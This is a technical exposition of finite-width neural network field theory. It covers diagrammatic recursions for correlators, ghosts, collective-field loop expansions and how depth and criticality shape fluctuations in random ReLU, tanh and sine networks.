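### An action for all layers

Banta, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories*, start from the joint distribution of every preactivation in the network. With layer ℓ−1 fixed, layer ℓ is again Gaussian, and its variance G now carries a layer label:

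G^(ℓ) = C_b + (C_W/n_(ℓ−1)) Σ_j σ(z_j^(ℓ−1))².

The joint density is the product of these Gaussian densities over the layers, with the first layer's fixed variance K^(1) as G^(1). Up to a constant, its action is

S = Σ_ℓ [ Σ_i (z_i^(ℓ))²/(2G^(ℓ)) + (n_ℓ/2) log G^(ℓ) ].

This is exact at any width. Each layer contributes a quadratic term and a logarithm, which comes from the normalising factor and needs separate treatment. The quadratic term is divided by G^(ℓ), which contains the neurons of layer ℓ−1, so adjacent layers interact.

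The Feynman rule follows from the trick used for the second layer: each pair of preactivations contributes a factor G^(ℓ), and an average over layer ℓ−1 follows. Banta and colleagues split each factor into its mean and its fluctuation:

G^(ℓ) = E[G^(ℓ)] + (C_W/n_(ℓ−1)) Σ_j Δ_j, with Δ_j = σ(z_j)² − E[σ(z_j)²].

The mean is the full propagator of layer ℓ. The fluctuation is an interaction that connects two preactivations of one neuron in layer ℓ to Δ_j of one neuron j in layer ℓ−1. For inputs x₁ and x₂, Δ_j(x₁,x₂) is σ_j(x₁)σ_j(x₂) minus its average.

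| Part of the diagram | Meaning | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Two solid lines meeting a wavy line | Two preactivations of one neuron in layer ℓ, coupled to Δ_j in layer ℓ−1 | C_W/n_(ℓ−1), summed over j |
| Blob | Average over layer ℓ−1 of everything attached to it | The value of that average |
| Solid line between two blobs | A preactivation of layer ℓ−1 that appears in both averages | 1/K |
| Lines that can be swapped without changing the diagram | Matchings that would otherwise be counted more than once | One over the number of such swaps, counting the trivial one |

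Every wavy line has to end in a blob, because Δ_j belongs to the layer that the calculation averages over. A blob containing a single Δ_j and nothing else is zero, since Δ_j has mean zero.

Banta and colleagues use diagrams to express the correlators of one layer in terms of those of the layer below, which gives the recursions directly. In a textbook field theory, diagrams instead express correlators in terms of the couplings in the action.

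### The two diagrams for V

The connected four-point correlator in layer ℓ for two different neurons has two vertices, one for each neuron. Their wavy lines end on Δ_j and Δ_k in layer ℓ−1:

V^(ℓ)/n_(ℓ−1) = (C_W/n_(ℓ−1))² Σ_j Σ_k E[Δ_j Δ_k]

If j and k are the same neuron, both wavy lines end in one blob, whose value at leading order is the Gaussian average ⟨Δ²⟩ = ⟨σ⁴⟩ − ⟨σ²⟩². There are n_(ℓ−1) such terms, so they add up to

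(C_W²/n_(ℓ−1)) (⟨σ⁴⟩ − ⟨σ²⟩²).

This contribution is new in each layer, and it would be there even if layer ℓ−1 were exactly Gaussian.

If j and k differ, free propagators cannot connect them, because different neurons are independent in the free theory. The lowest-order connection is the connected four-point correlator of layer ℓ−1, V^(ℓ−1)/n_(ℓ−2), with two legs going to neuron j and two to neuron k. The diagram has a small blob for this correlator in the middle and a larger blob on either side. Each larger blob contains one Δ and two preactivations. The sum over about n_(ℓ−1)² such pairs of neurons cancels the two factors of 1/n_(ℓ−1) from the vertices. The result is of order 1/n because the correlator's factor of 1/n_(ℓ−2) remains.

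Two details fix the coefficient. Swapping the two lines that go to neuron j leaves the diagram unchanged, and so does swapping the two that go to neuron k, so the symmetry factor is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The four internal lines also need correcting. A correlator by definition includes the propagators on its legs, so each line between the small blob and a larger one appears in both. An inverse propagator 1/K on each line removes the duplicate. Removing the propagators from the legs of a correlator is what field theorists call amputation. The diagram's value is

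(C_W²/(4n_(ℓ−2))) (V^(ℓ−1)/K⁴) ⟨Δz²⟩²,

where K is the kernel of layer ℓ−1. Multiplying the two contributions by n_(ℓ−1) and moving up one layer reproduces the recursion from the single-layer action, since ⟨Δz²⟩ = ⟨σ²(z² − K)⟩.

Wick's rule simplifies the larger blobs. Pairing the two z's with each other gives ⟨Δ⟩ = 0, so both have to pair with z's inside Δ, and each such pairing produces a factor K and a derivative. Hence ⟨Δz²⟩ = K²⟨(σ²)″⟩, where the primes denote derivatives with respect to z. The factors of K cancel the inverse propagators, leaving

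V^(ℓ)/n_(ℓ−1) = (C_W²/n_(ℓ−1)) (⟨σ⁴⟩ − ⟨σ²⟩²) + χ² V^(ℓ−1)/n_(ℓ−2), with χ = (C_W/2)⟨(σ²)″⟩.

The susceptibility χ is the derivative of the kernel map C_b + C_W⟨σ²⟩ with respect to K, and it equals 1 for networks at criticality. Banta and colleagues show that the same subdiagram determines how a change in any higher connected correlator passes from layer to layer.

The law of total variance gives the same formula without diagrams. If we fix everything up to layer ℓ−2, layer ℓ−1 consists of independent Gaussian neurons with variance G^(ℓ−1). G^(ℓ) still varies because it averages over finitely many of these neurons, and the diagram with one neuron gives this variance. The mean of G^(ℓ) also shifts by χ times any change in G^(ℓ−1), which adds χ² times the variance of G^(ℓ−1). The diagram with two neurons gives this second term.

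The error-function network from the first example, with C_W = 1, no biases and variance 1 in the first layer, has K = 0.465 and V = 0.121 in its second layer. In the third layer, the one-neuron diagram contributes 0.085. The susceptibility χ is 0.39, so the two-neuron diagram passes on χ² = 0.15 of the previous V, which is 0.018 if the hidden layers have equal widths. The total is V = 0.103. In a ReLU network with C_W = 2, χ is 1, so the two-neuron diagram passes on all of the previous V. In the third layer it contributes 5K², and the one-neuron diagram adds another 5K². The sum, 10K², agrees with Yaida's solution of the recursion.

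Widening layer 2 of either network shrinks the one-neuron contribution to the correlator in layer 3 but not the inherited contribution, which depends only on the width of layer 1.

Banta and colleagues connect this with the action for one layer by integrating out every layer except ℓ, which leaves a quartic coupling λ. The diagram for the connected four-point correlator is then a cross with λ at its centre and a propagator K on each leg, so K⁴λ = V^(ℓ)/n_(ℓ−1), up to terms of order 1/n². λ therefore equals v at leading order.

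### The variance and the six-point correlator

The rules also give the self-energy correction, which has two diagrams of its own. In one, the two preactivations attached to Δ_j pair up through a propagator that already carries the correction S from the layer below. Its symmetry factor is 1/2, and its value is χS^(ℓ−1)/n_(ℓ−2). In the other, all four legs of the connected four-point correlator attach to the same Δ_j, with a symmetry factor of 1/8. If F(K) denotes the kernel map, the recursion is

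S^(ℓ)/n_(ℓ−1) = [χS^(ℓ−1) + ½ F″(K) V^(ℓ−1)]/n_(ℓ−2).

The V term follows from a Taylor expansion. The next layer's variance is the average of F(G), and because G fluctuates, this average differs from F at the mean of G by half of F″ times the variance of G. For a ReLU network without biases, F is linear, so F″ is zero and the variance gets no correction. For σ(z) = z² without biases, F = 3C_W K², so the third layer has S = 3C_W V^(2) when the hidden layers have equal widths.

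In the diagram with four legs on one Δ_j, some pairings join two of the four legs to each other instead of to Δ_j. Including these pairings would count them twice, because they describe a four-point vertex with a closed loop, which is a correction to the propagator already included in the diagram with S. Banta and colleagues define a special blob that leaves them out.

The connected six-point correlator involves three Δ's, and its diagrams depend on how many of their neurons coincide. If all three Δ's belong to the same neuron, the diagram contains the third cumulant of C_W σ². With two distinct neurons, the four-point correlator of the layer below connects them. With three, they are connected by either the six-point correlator of the layer below or two four-point correlators. At equal widths, these four sources contribute 44, 150, 44 and 0, in that order, to the third cumulant of G in layer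 3 of the ReLU network, in units of K³/n². The total of 238 can be checked exactly because rescaling the input of a ReLU layer only rescales its output. G in layer 3 is therefore K times a product of two independent random factors, and the third cumulant of that product is also 238/n² at this order.

Banta and colleagues extended the calculation to eight points for arbitrary inputs. They checked their results using a separate algebraic method from Hanin, who had published the six-point and eight-point equations for a single input. The results agreed after some errors in an earlier version of Hanin's paper were corrected. Banta and colleagues also named the NTK as an obvious next case for the diagrammatic method, and Guillen and colleagues have since used diagrams to compute its corrections.

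### The determinant and the ghosts

The action for all layers contains the term (n_ℓ/2) log G^(ℓ), which none of the diagrams so far includes. With several inputs, G^(ℓ) is a matrix, and log G^(ℓ) becomes the logarithm of its determinant. For an ordinary Gaussian the term is a constant that one can ignore, but here it depends on the neurons of layer ℓ−1.

Dropping it would give wrong answers, because integrating over the neurons of layer ℓ would then give (2πG^(ℓ))^(n_ℓ/2) instead of a constant, and draws of layer ℓ−1 with a large G^(ℓ) would carry extra weight. If layer ℓ has 100 neurons, a draw whose G^(ℓ) is 10% above the mean would count 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 times as much as a draw at the mean. The statistics of layer ℓ−1 would therefore depend on the width of the layer above it, which is impossible in this network because signals only travel forward.

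Diagrams require a sum of products of fields, which a determinant is not, so Banta and colleagues rewrite the determinant as an integral over additional variables called ghosts. Ghosts come in pairs, ψ̄ and ψ, that anticommute (ψ̄ψ = −ψψ̄), and each ghost squares to zero. The series for exp(aψ̄ψ) therefore stops at 1 + aψ̄ψ, and its integral over the pair is defined to equal the coefficient a, whereas an ordinary Gaussian integral over exp(−az²/2) is proportional to a^(−1/2). With n_ℓ/2 ghost pairs and a = 1/G^(ℓ), the integral gives (G^(ℓ))^(−n_ℓ/2), the factor needed for the determinant.

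The name "ghosts" comes from the Faddeev–Popov procedure in gauge theory. There, different field configurations can describe the same physical state. Choosing one representative of each state produces a determinant, which is also written with ghosts. Banta and colleagues call the analogy "superficial". In both settings, ghosts are only a calculation tool.

The effect on the loops is easiest to see in the action for one layer. At a single input, the quartic terms that Banta and colleagues obtain, two of which involve ghosts, combine into a square:

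−(λ/8) (Σ_i z_i² − 2Σ ψ̄ψ)²

The neuron sum has n_ℓ terms, each with average K, so its average is n_ℓK. The ghost sum has n_ℓ/2 terms, each with average K, and the factor 2 brings its average to n_ℓK too, so the bracket averages to zero. A loop with a free neuron label replaces one of the two brackets by its average, so the neuron loop and the ghost loop cancel. The m in the variance formula came from such a loop, so the cancellation also removes the correction of order n/n. The remaining loop, in which every leg belongs to the same neuron, contributes λK³, which is of order 1/n however wide layer ℓ is. The same cancellation removes the loops of order n/n² from the four-point correlator.

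Zhang's slides on the paper, *Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories*, attribute the cancellation to the direction of the network. The neurons of layer ℓ interact with the layers on both sides, but their ghosts interact only with layer ℓ−1, and with the opposite sign. Loops of neurons and ghosts in layer ℓ therefore cancel in their effect on layer ℓ−1, while the neurons still influence layer ℓ+1.

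The calculation of V needed no ghosts because it averaged over layer ℓ with layer ℓ−1 fixed, and the Gaussian density of layer ℓ, including its normalising factor, integrates to one. *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory* (2024) avoids ghosts in a related model in the same way, by always integrating over the hidden features before their inputs.

Integrating out the ghosts instead returns the single-layer action of Roberts and Yaida, along with its large loops, so one must again either make the layer much narrower than the one before it or marginalise over all but a few neurons. Banta and colleagues give the width condition in a footnote as n_ℓ ≫ n_(ℓ−1), but the indices appear to be swapped, since the correction in the formula for k grows with n_ℓ/n_(ℓ−1).

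### Rebuilding the action from the correlators

Both schemes use the network's layer-by-layer structure. *Neural Network Field Theories* (Demirtas, Halverson and colleagues, 2023) instead starts from the connected correlators, whatever their source, and derives the action from them. The method builds on the Edgeworth expansion, a classical series that reconstructs a probability density from its cumulants.

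One variable is enough to show the idea. Let it have variance K and a small fourth cumulant c. The logarithm of its generating function is KJ²/2 + cJ⁴/24, plus higher terms. Transforming back gives the same Hermite correction to the Gaussian as in Yaida's rule, now with the coefficient c/(24K⁴). Minus the logarithm of this density is the action,

S(z) = z²/(2K) − (c/(24K⁴)) (z⁴ − 6Kz²),

up to a constant. The quartic coupling, in the convention g z⁴/24, is g = −c/K⁴, which inverts the earlier result that the fourth cumulant is −gK⁴. For a neuron in a wide network, c is 3V/n_(ℓ−1), and the quadratic term then gives k = K − 3V/(2n_(ℓ−1)K), in agreement with the single-layer formula at m = 1.

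Diagrams can also be used in reverse, to compute couplings from connected correlators. The connected correlator then sits at the centre of the cross, and each leg carries an inverse propagator. Demirtas and colleagues give rules of this kind for building the action order by order. Their expansion parameter need not be 1/n, and they also treat networks that are non-Gaussian because their parameters are slightly dependent on each other.

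Halverson, Maiti and Stoner (2020) had earlier taken a more direct approach in *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory*. They assumed an action with a Gaussian part plus the integral of λf(x)⁴ + κf(x)⁶ over input space, where f is the network's output, and derived Feynman rules from it. In their experiments κ was negligible, and the quartic term was the only correction needed to explain the finite-width data.

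That quartic term is local: it multiplies four copies of the output at the same input x. The coupling in the layer-by-layer calculations, V^(ab)(cd)/n_(ℓ−1), connects outputs at up to four different inputs. Ferko and Mutchler (2026), in *Neural Network Field Theory at Finite Width*, report that reducing a network representation of a free theory to finite width often introduces non-local interactions of order 1/n, which the Edgeworth expansion can describe. They know of no general proof that a finite network must be non-local.

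## What do the leading and sub-leading terms represent, and where are the loops?

From here on, every hidden layer has the same width n. The diagrams yield a growing list of quantities, including K, V, S and the six-point correlator. Their sizes differ by powers of n, so a calculation that stops at a given power of 1/n needs only a few of them.

### Power counting

As shown earlier, the connected 2k-point correlator of a neuron is of order 1/n^(k−1), because it is proportional to the k-th cumulant of G, the neurons' variance given the layer below. Hanin calls averages over a layer, such as G, "collective observables". The two-point correlator (k = 1) is of order one and expands as K + S/n + ….

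| Quantity | Size | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | The average network: the variance that every draw has at infinite width |
| V/n | 1/n | Variation between random seeds: the variance of G from one draw to the next |
| S/n | 1/n | Shift of the average: how far the mean of G moves away from K |
| U/n² | 1/n² | Lopsidedness of the variation between seeds: the third cumulant of G, which gives the six-point correlator |
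| Next terms of the two- and four-point correlators | 1/n² | A further shift of the average, and a change in the amount of variation |

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random generator, so two seeds give two draws of the weights.

Yaida's rule for the average of a function f of one preactivation needs only K, V and S at order 1/n. Written as a series in the fluctuations of G, the rule also shows what comes next:

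E[f(z)] = ⟨f⟩ + ½ E[G−K] ⟨f″⟩ + ⅛ E[(G−K)²] ⟨f⁗⟩ + …,

Here the mean of G−K is S/n and the mean of (G−K)² is V/n, up to terms of order 1/n². Higher powers of G−K contribute only at order 1/n² and beyond. Hanin proves an expansion of this kind to any order in 1/n. It covers several neurons and several inputs at once, and also functions of the network's derivatives with respect to its input.

The next two terms of the series both enter at order 1/n². The third power of G−K brings in the six-point vertex U, the only new kind of correlator at this order, along with a product of S and V. The fourth power contributes 3V²/n², because the fluctuations of G are Gaussian to leading order and Wick's rule applies to them too.

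The number of entries to compute at each order rises steeply with the number of inputs. For ten inputs, the kernel has 55 distinct entries. V has 1,540, since it pairs the kernel's entries with each other, and the six-point vertex has 29,260, since it takes them three at a time.

### Why the average shifts

The previous section derived the recursion for S from two diagrams and traced its V term to a Taylor expansion of the kernel map F. Both terms follow from one identity, which holds at any width:

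E[G^(ℓ+1)] = E[F(G^(ℓ))]

At equal widths, expanding F around K gives

S^(ℓ+1) = χ S^(ℓ) + ½ F″(K) V^(ℓ).

The term with χ passes an existing shift to the next layer, while the term with V creates a new one even if the mean of G^(ℓ) is exactly K. Suppose that F is concave, and that half of the networks have G = 0.2 and the other half G = 0.4. F(0.4) is then above F(0.3) by less than F(0.2) is below it, so the average output variance is lower than F(0.3). If F is convex, the average is higher than F(0.3).

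For a ReLU network with a single input, F is a straight line, with or without biases, so S is zero in every layer and the variation from seed to seed does not shift the average.

For two different inputs there is a shift. The covariance that a ReLU layer passes on depends on the angle between the inputs, and this dependence is curved. With C_W = 2 and no biases, the kernel map for the covariance is

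F₁₂ = (1/π) [ √(K₁₁K₂₂ − K₁₂²) + K₁₂(π − θ) ], with cos θ = K₁₂/√(K₁₁K₂₂).

Two inputs with variance 1 and covariance 0 in the first layer have, at infinite width, a covariance of 1/π ≈ 0.318 in the second layer and 0.494 in the third. The same Taylor expansion, now with the second derivatives in K₁₁, K₂₂ and K₁₂ and the matching entries of V, shifts the third-layer covariance by −0.286/n and leaves both variances at 1. At width 100 the average covariance is 0.491. As Yaida found, a deep linear network has no shift, because its kernel map is linear in every entry.

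### A sine network, layer by layer

The sine function makes a good worked example, since all its Gaussian averages are elementary. Take σ(z) = sin z, C_W = 1, C_b = 0, and an input for which the first layer has K = 1/2. For a Gaussian z with variance K, the average of cos 2z is e^(−2K). Since sin²z = (1 − cos 2z)/2, the kernel map and its derivatives are

F(K) = (1 − e^(−2K))/2, χ = e^(−2K), F″ = −2e^(−2K).

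The four-point vertex needs the variance of sin²z, which works out as (1 − e^(−4K))²/8.

The first layer is exactly Gaussian, so its V and S are zero. In the second layer K = (1 − e^(−1))/2 ≈ 0.316 and V = (1 − e^(−2))²/8 ≈ 0.0935. S is still zero, because both of its sources are zero in the first layer. The third layer has K ≈ 0.234. Its inherited shift is zero too, so the whole correction comes from V:

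S = ½ × (−2 × 0.531) × 0.0935 ≈ −0.050

The average variance in the third layer is therefore 0.234 − 0.050/n. In the fourth layer, the shift from the third layer contributes 0.626 × (−0.050) = −0.031 to the coefficient of 1/n, and the new V contributes −0.057.

| Layer | K | V | S | χ to the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.0935 | 0 | 0.531 |
| 3 | 0.234 | 0.0908 | −0.050 | 0.626 |
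| 4 | 0.187 | 0.0818 | −0.088 | 0.688 |

The third-layer variance at any width is exactly (1 − E[e^(−2G)])/2, where G is the second-layer variance, an average of n independent copies of sin²z. The average of the exponential is therefore the n-th power of a single Gaussian average, which is easy to compute numerically. For n = 10 the exact variance is 0.22934, compared with 0.23427 at infinite width and 0.22930 from the formula with S. The six-point term and the V² term together add 0.0036/n², which raises the prediction to 0.22934. Even for n = 1, where an expansion in 1/n can't be expected to be accurate, the first-order formula gives 0.185 and the exact answer is 0.190.

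The agreement is this close partly by luck. The two contributions at order 1/n², +0.0083 and −0.0046, partly cancel, and G cannot have a long tail because a sine never exceeds one.

### The shift is much smaller than the spread

S/n and V/n are of the same order, but V/n is a variance, so two networks typically differ by an amount of order √(V/n). When n is large, this is much larger than the shift S/n. In the third layer of the sine network with n = 100, the average variance shifts by 0.0005, or 0.2 per cent, while the variance in a single network typically differs from the average by 0.030, or 13 per cent.

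Kawase and Ota (2026), in *Collective Kernel EFT for Pre-activation ResNets*, describe the two effects as complementary. An ensemble's mean kernel can be accurate even if its members vary widely, or inaccurate even if they vary little. A single training run from one seed mostly shows the variation, and the shift in the mean becomes visible only in an average over many seeds. For the sine network, it takes about 37n networks, or 3,700 at width n = 100, to reduce the standard error of the average to the size of the shift. Kawase and Ota sampled five million networks of width 64 to measure quantities of this kind.

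### The random variance as a field

So far the formulas contain powers of 1/n but no loops. The loops appear once G itself becomes the variable of the theory.

This works because the neurons of layer ℓ depend on everything below them only through G^(ℓ). Given G^(ℓ), the next variance is an average of n independent terms, and its distribution is known. For a single input, the network is therefore a random chain G^(1) → G^(2) → G^(3) → …, where each step applies the kernel map and adds noise of order 1/√n. Physicists call a variable like G, which stands for the joint effect of many others, a collective field.

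The probability of one step has an exact formula. Writing G′ for the next variance and t for an auxiliary variable,

p(G′|G) = (n/2π) ∫ dt exp(−n [ itG′ − w(t,G) ]), with w(t,G) = log⟨exp(it(C_b + C_W σ(z)²))⟩,

where z has variance G. This is the usual Fourier formula for the density of an average of n independent terms. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a whole chain as an integral of exp(−nA), where A is the sum of the square brackets over the layers. The width appears in front of A and nowhere inside it. The constant factors n/2π don't depend on G, so this version needs no determinant and no ghosts. Kawase and Ota get rid of the ghosts with the same Fourier step.

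Quantum field theory also has a factor in front of the whole action. In the version that resembles statistics, a configuration has weight exp(−S/ħ), where Planck's constant ħ sets the size of the quantum fluctuations. The classical solution dominates as ħ goes to zero. Here 1/n takes the place of ħ, and the infinitely wide network takes the place of the classical solution. The analogy concerns only how the fluctuations are organised, since nothing about the network is quantum.

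The classical solution is the saddle point, where the exponent does not change to first order. At t = 0, w is zero for every G and its slope in t is iF(G), so the exponent is stationary if G′ = F(G). This is the kernel map, so the kernel K is the saddle point of the collective theory.

Fluctuations around the saddle point give everything else. The quadratic part of nA is proportional to n, so each line of a diagram, which is the inverse of that part, contributes 1/n. Each vertex contributes n. Take a connected diagram with k outer ends. The number of loops is the number of inner lines minus the number of vertices, plus one. Counting the powers then gives

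order in 1/n = (k − 1) + number of loops.

| | No loops | One loop | Two loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of G (two-point correlator) | K | S/n | 1/n² |
| Variance of G (four-point correlator) | V/n | 1/n² | 1/n³ |
| Third cumulant of G (six-point correlator) | U/n² | 1/n³ | 1/n⁴ |

The single variable with a quartic term, from the first section, obeys the same rule with g in place of 1/n.

### What the diagrams look like

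V is a tree-level diagram in which a single line of G connects a pair of preactivations of neuron i to a pair of preactivations of neuron j. The neurons affect each other's statistics by exchanging a fluctuation of their common variance, much as two electrons interact by exchanging a photon. The recursion for V has two terms because the line can begin either in the layer just below or further down.

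The diagram for S contains a loop. The curvature of the kernel map gives a vertex of strength F″/2 at which two lines of G enter and one leaves. Joining the two incoming lines makes a closed loop on a single stem, which physicists call a tadpole. The loop contributes V/n, so the diagram's value is ½F″V/n, and the stem multiplies this by χ at each later layer. Kawase and Ota derive the same tadpole for networks in which depth is continuous. Their theory has another vertex because the strength of the noise also depends on G, but this vertex adds nothing to the mean. In the chain above, the corresponding contribution is zero because the noise averages to zero whatever its strength.

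These are loops of G, and each one contributes a full factor of 1/n. They differ from the neuron loops of the previous section, which could cancel a factor of 1/n, because w in the collective theory already includes the sum over neurons.

The tadpole gives a wrong answer if G is replaced as the collective field by the average of z² over a layer's neurons, which one can measure directly in a network. As calculated earlier, the noise of the individual neurons raises the variance of this average to (V + 2K²)/n at a single input. With this larger variance, the tadpole would predict a shift of −0.18/n in the second layer of the sine network, where the exact shift is zero.

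Kawase and Ota face this problem because they study residual networks, in which each block adds a small change to the values of the previous block. Each neuron carries its own value forward, so the layer's preactivations are no longer Gaussian given one common variance, and the natural field to use is their average square. Kawase and Ota cancel the spurious tadpole by subtracting the 2K² part. This completes the formula at order 1/n in a fully connected network, but in residual networks it leaves an error that grows with depth, because the average square does not include all the information the neurons carry forward. In their tests with tanh, a theory that keeps only this field still predicts the seed-to-seed variation to within a few per cent.

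With several inputs, G is a matrix, and the same argument holds with matrices in place of numbers. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) applies this approach to networks during training. Its fields are kernels that change as the network learns. Their weight is again the exponential of minus the width times an action, and the infinite-width theory is again the saddle point. An appendix sketches the finite-width corrections as a Taylor expansion around that saddle point.

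### Other meanings of "loop"

Papers use "loop" to mean different things. *The edge of chaos* (Grosvenor and Jefferson, 2021) also computes loop corrections to the two-point correlator, but some of its loops do not shrink as the width grows.

They start from a continuous-time recurrent network, which includes feedforward networks as a special case, with depth in place of time. They write a field theory for the network's states, replace tanh with the first two terms of its series, and expand around a mean-field solution, which they identify with tree level. The corrections come from two infinite families of diagrams. The "cactus" diagrams contribute at order one, and the "mushroom" diagrams contribute at order T/N, where T is the depth and N is the width.

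The comparison is with the O(N) vector model, a standard exercise in field theory. Its field has N components, and its action depends only on the sum of their squares. The quartic coupling is λ/N, with λ fixed as N grows. As in the bubble diagrams of the previous section, each closed loop sums over N components and cancels the 1/N from a coupling, so diagrams with any number of these loops contribute at the same order in 1/N. Their sum is a series in λ, which physicists call the 't Hooft coupling. In the network, the weights have variance σ_w²/N and a closed loop sums over N neurons, so σ_w², written C_W above, plays the role of λ.

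A linear network shows how loops of order one arise. Its kernel map is K′ = C_b + C_W K, and for C_W below one the variance settles at

C_b/(1 − C_W) = C_b (1 + C_W + C_W² + …).

An expansion that treats the random weights as the interaction produces this series one loop at a time. Each loop contributes a factor of C_W/n from the weights and a factor of n from the sum over neurons, which multiply to C_W. With C_b = 1 and C_W = 0.5, the terms are 1, 0.5, 0.25, ..., and they add up to 2. In the collective theory, the same number is the fixed point of the kernel map, at tree level. The O(N) model can be simplified in the same way. Introducing a new field for the sum of squares puts a factor of N in front of the action, and each loop then contributes a factor of 1/N.

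Grosvenor and Jefferson make a similar distinction. They treat the order-one terms as fluctuations within the ensemble rather than true interactions, since these terms remain when T/N goes to zero and the theory is Gaussian again. Only the terms of order T/N are finite-width effects. They are the counterpart of S/n, with a factor of depth that the next section explains. It is less clear whether the order-one terms are already part of the kernel K. Grosvenor and Jefferson find that their mean-field correlator differs from the central limit theorem's correlator even at infinite width, and they leave open whether the central limit theorem's correlator already includes the cacti.

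Their approach also has a narrower range, because the cactus series converges only if σ_w² is small enough. The theory therefore becomes unreliable near the critical point, where it would be most useful. They find that the corrections change the distance over which a signal survives in the network but do not seem to move the critical point, and they advise scepticism about the second result. The expansion in loops of G has no such condition on C_W, because the saddle point already includes all powers of C_W.

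The network and the O(N) model can be solved by the same large-N method, but the network lacks the model's full symmetry. Gaussian weights make the distribution of a layer's preactivations symmetric under rotations that mix its neurons, as in the O(N) model. But the activation function acts on each neuron separately, and unless it is linear, the next layer depends on Σσ(z)² rather than the rotation-invariant Σz².

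A third meaning comes from physicists who use networks to build field theories. *Viability of perturbative expansion for quantum field theories on neurons* (2025) represents an interacting scalar field with N neurons. Its "one loop" refers to the ordinary loops of the field theory, which come from the theory's own coupling and exist even at infinite N. The width gives a separate expansion. For the free field, the finite-width part of a connected 2k-point correlator begins at 1/N^(k−1), as it does for a random network. In the interacting theory, the two expansions mix. At one loop, the six-point correlator has corrections of order 1/N that grow without bound as the theory includes shorter distances, even after redefining the mass and coupling removes the divergences in the two- and four-point correlators.

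## Why does depth matter as much as width?

Every correction so far has been a power of 1/n times a coefficient that depends on the layer. In a ReLU network with C_W = 2 and no biases, V is 5K² in the second layer, 10K² in the third, and keeps rising with depth. In a network of 100 layers, the coefficient can be larger than the width that divides it.

### New and inherited fluctuations

At a single input and equal widths, the recursion for V is

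V^(ℓ+1) = C_W² (⟨σ⁴⟩ − ⟨σ²⟩²) + χ² V^(ℓ), with V^(1) = 0.

As before, the first term is the variation a layer adds, and the second is the variation it inherits. Over 50 layers, a steady χ of 1.1 multiplies inherited variation by about 14,000, and a steady χ of 0.9 divides it by about 38,000. It stays the same only if χ = 1. Each layer then adds its own contribution, and if K is also constant, V grows linearly with depth.

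V/(nK²) measures the strength of the fluctuations, because it is the relative variance of G from one network to the next. V alone is not enough, because K also changes with depth. A ReLU network without biases has χ = C_W/2 at every K, so K is multiplied by χ at each layer and V^(ℓ) = 5(ℓ−1)K². K and V both explode with depth if C_W = 3 and vanish if C_W = 1, but V/K² is 5(ℓ−1) in both cases.

In other networks, χ < 1 keeps even the ratio V/K² small. If C_W is raised from 1 to 2 in the sine network of the previous section, the kernel has a stable value at K = 0.797, where χ = 0.41. V settles at 0.55, where each layer adds as much variation as it removes, and V/K² never rises far above 0.87 at any depth. C_W = 2 would be a good choice if small fluctuations were the only goal.

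### Criticality takes two conditions

That network has a different problem, which appears only with two inputs. For two nearby inputs, the average squared distance between their preactivations changes at each layer by the factor

χ⊥ = C_W ⟨σ′(z)²⟩,

a second susceptibility. In the sine network with C_W = 2, it is 1.20. Over 50 layers, a tiny squared distance grows by a factor of about 10,000, so inputs that are almost identical end up with nearly unrelated outputs. When χ⊥ is below one, different inputs converge instead, and the output barely depends on the input.

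Roberts and Yaida therefore call a network critical if its kernel map has a fixed point K* at which χ and χ⊥ both equal one. Mathematicians have a similar classification. In *Phase Transitions in the Fluctuations of Functionals of Random Neural Networks* (2026), the derivative of the covariance function determines which of three classes an infinitely wide network falls into as depth grows.

Two susceptibilities and two adjustable variances might suggest that every activation function has a critical point. Hanin uses an identity that shows why this is not so:

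χ = χ⊥ + C_W ⟨σ(z)σ″(z)⟩.

Both susceptibilities can equal one only if the average of σσ″ is zero. For the ReLU it always is, because the function is linear on each side of zero and equals zero there. Both susceptibilities are then C_W/2, and the critical choice is C_W = 2 and C_b = 0. For tanh, σσ″ is negative at every z except zero, so the average is zero only at K = 0. The critical choice is then C_W = 1/σ′(0)² = 1 and C_b = 0.

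Roberts and Yaida find no critical point for the sigmoid or softplus activation functions. The GELU, a smoothed ReLU, has one at K* ≈ 3.56 with C_W ≈ 1.98 and C_b ≈ 0.17, but kernels that start above K* move toward it with depth, while those that start below move away.

### Two classes of activation function

Most of the analysis concerns two families, which Roberts and Yaida call universality classes, a term from the physics of phase transitions. Members of a class follow the same power laws in depth, but some of their coefficients differ.

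The scale-invariant class contains the activation functions made of two straight lines that meet at zero, such as the ReLU, the leaky ReLU and the linear function. At criticality, K keeps its first-layer value in every layer, whatever that value is. Each layer therefore adds the same amount of variation, which raises V/K² by 5 for the ReLU and by 2 for the linear function.

The other class, K* = 0, contains smooth functions such as tanh and sine that pass through zero and flatten out on either side. Near K = 0, their critical kernel map is F(K) = K − aK² + …, with a = 1 for sine and a = 2 for tanh. Each layer shrinks the kernel by a fraction aK, so the shrinking slows as K falls. At large depth ℓ, K ≈ 1/(aℓ) whatever the input was, so the signal fades as a power of depth rather than exponentially.

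The growth of V/K² follows from the same expansion. When K is small, the function is nearly linear, so each layer adds about 2 to the ratio, as in a linear network. The inherited part of V is multiplied by χ² ≈ 1 − 4aK, while K² is multiplied by about 1 − 2aK. The inherited ratio therefore loses a fraction 2aK ≈ 2/ℓ at each layer:

r^(ℓ+1) ≈ 2 + (1 − 2/ℓ) r^(ℓ), where r = V/K².

Substituting r = cℓ gives c = 2 − 2c, so c = 2/3. The constant a cancels, so tanh and sine have the same growth rate. This rate differs from the linear network's because flattening makes a layer with an unusually large G shrink its signal more than a typical layer does, which partly undoes the fluctuation.

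The sine network at C_W = 1 behaves this way after a few layers. From layer 4 to layer 10, V falls from 0.082 to 0.047, but K² falls faster, so V/K² rises from 2.34 to 6.38, an average of 0.67 per layer.

| Network (Gaussian weights) | K at large depth | V at large depth | Growth of V/K² per layer | Layers until V/(nK²) ≈ 0.5 at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, C_W = 2, no biases | constant | ∝ ℓ | 5 | 10 |
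| Linear, C_W = 1, no biases | constant | ∝ ℓ | 2 | 25 |
| ReLU, C_W = 2, with biases | ∝ ℓ | ∝ ℓ³ | 5/3 | 30 |
| tanh or sine, C_W = 1, no biases | ∝ 1/ℓ | ∝ 1/ℓ | 2/3 | 75 |

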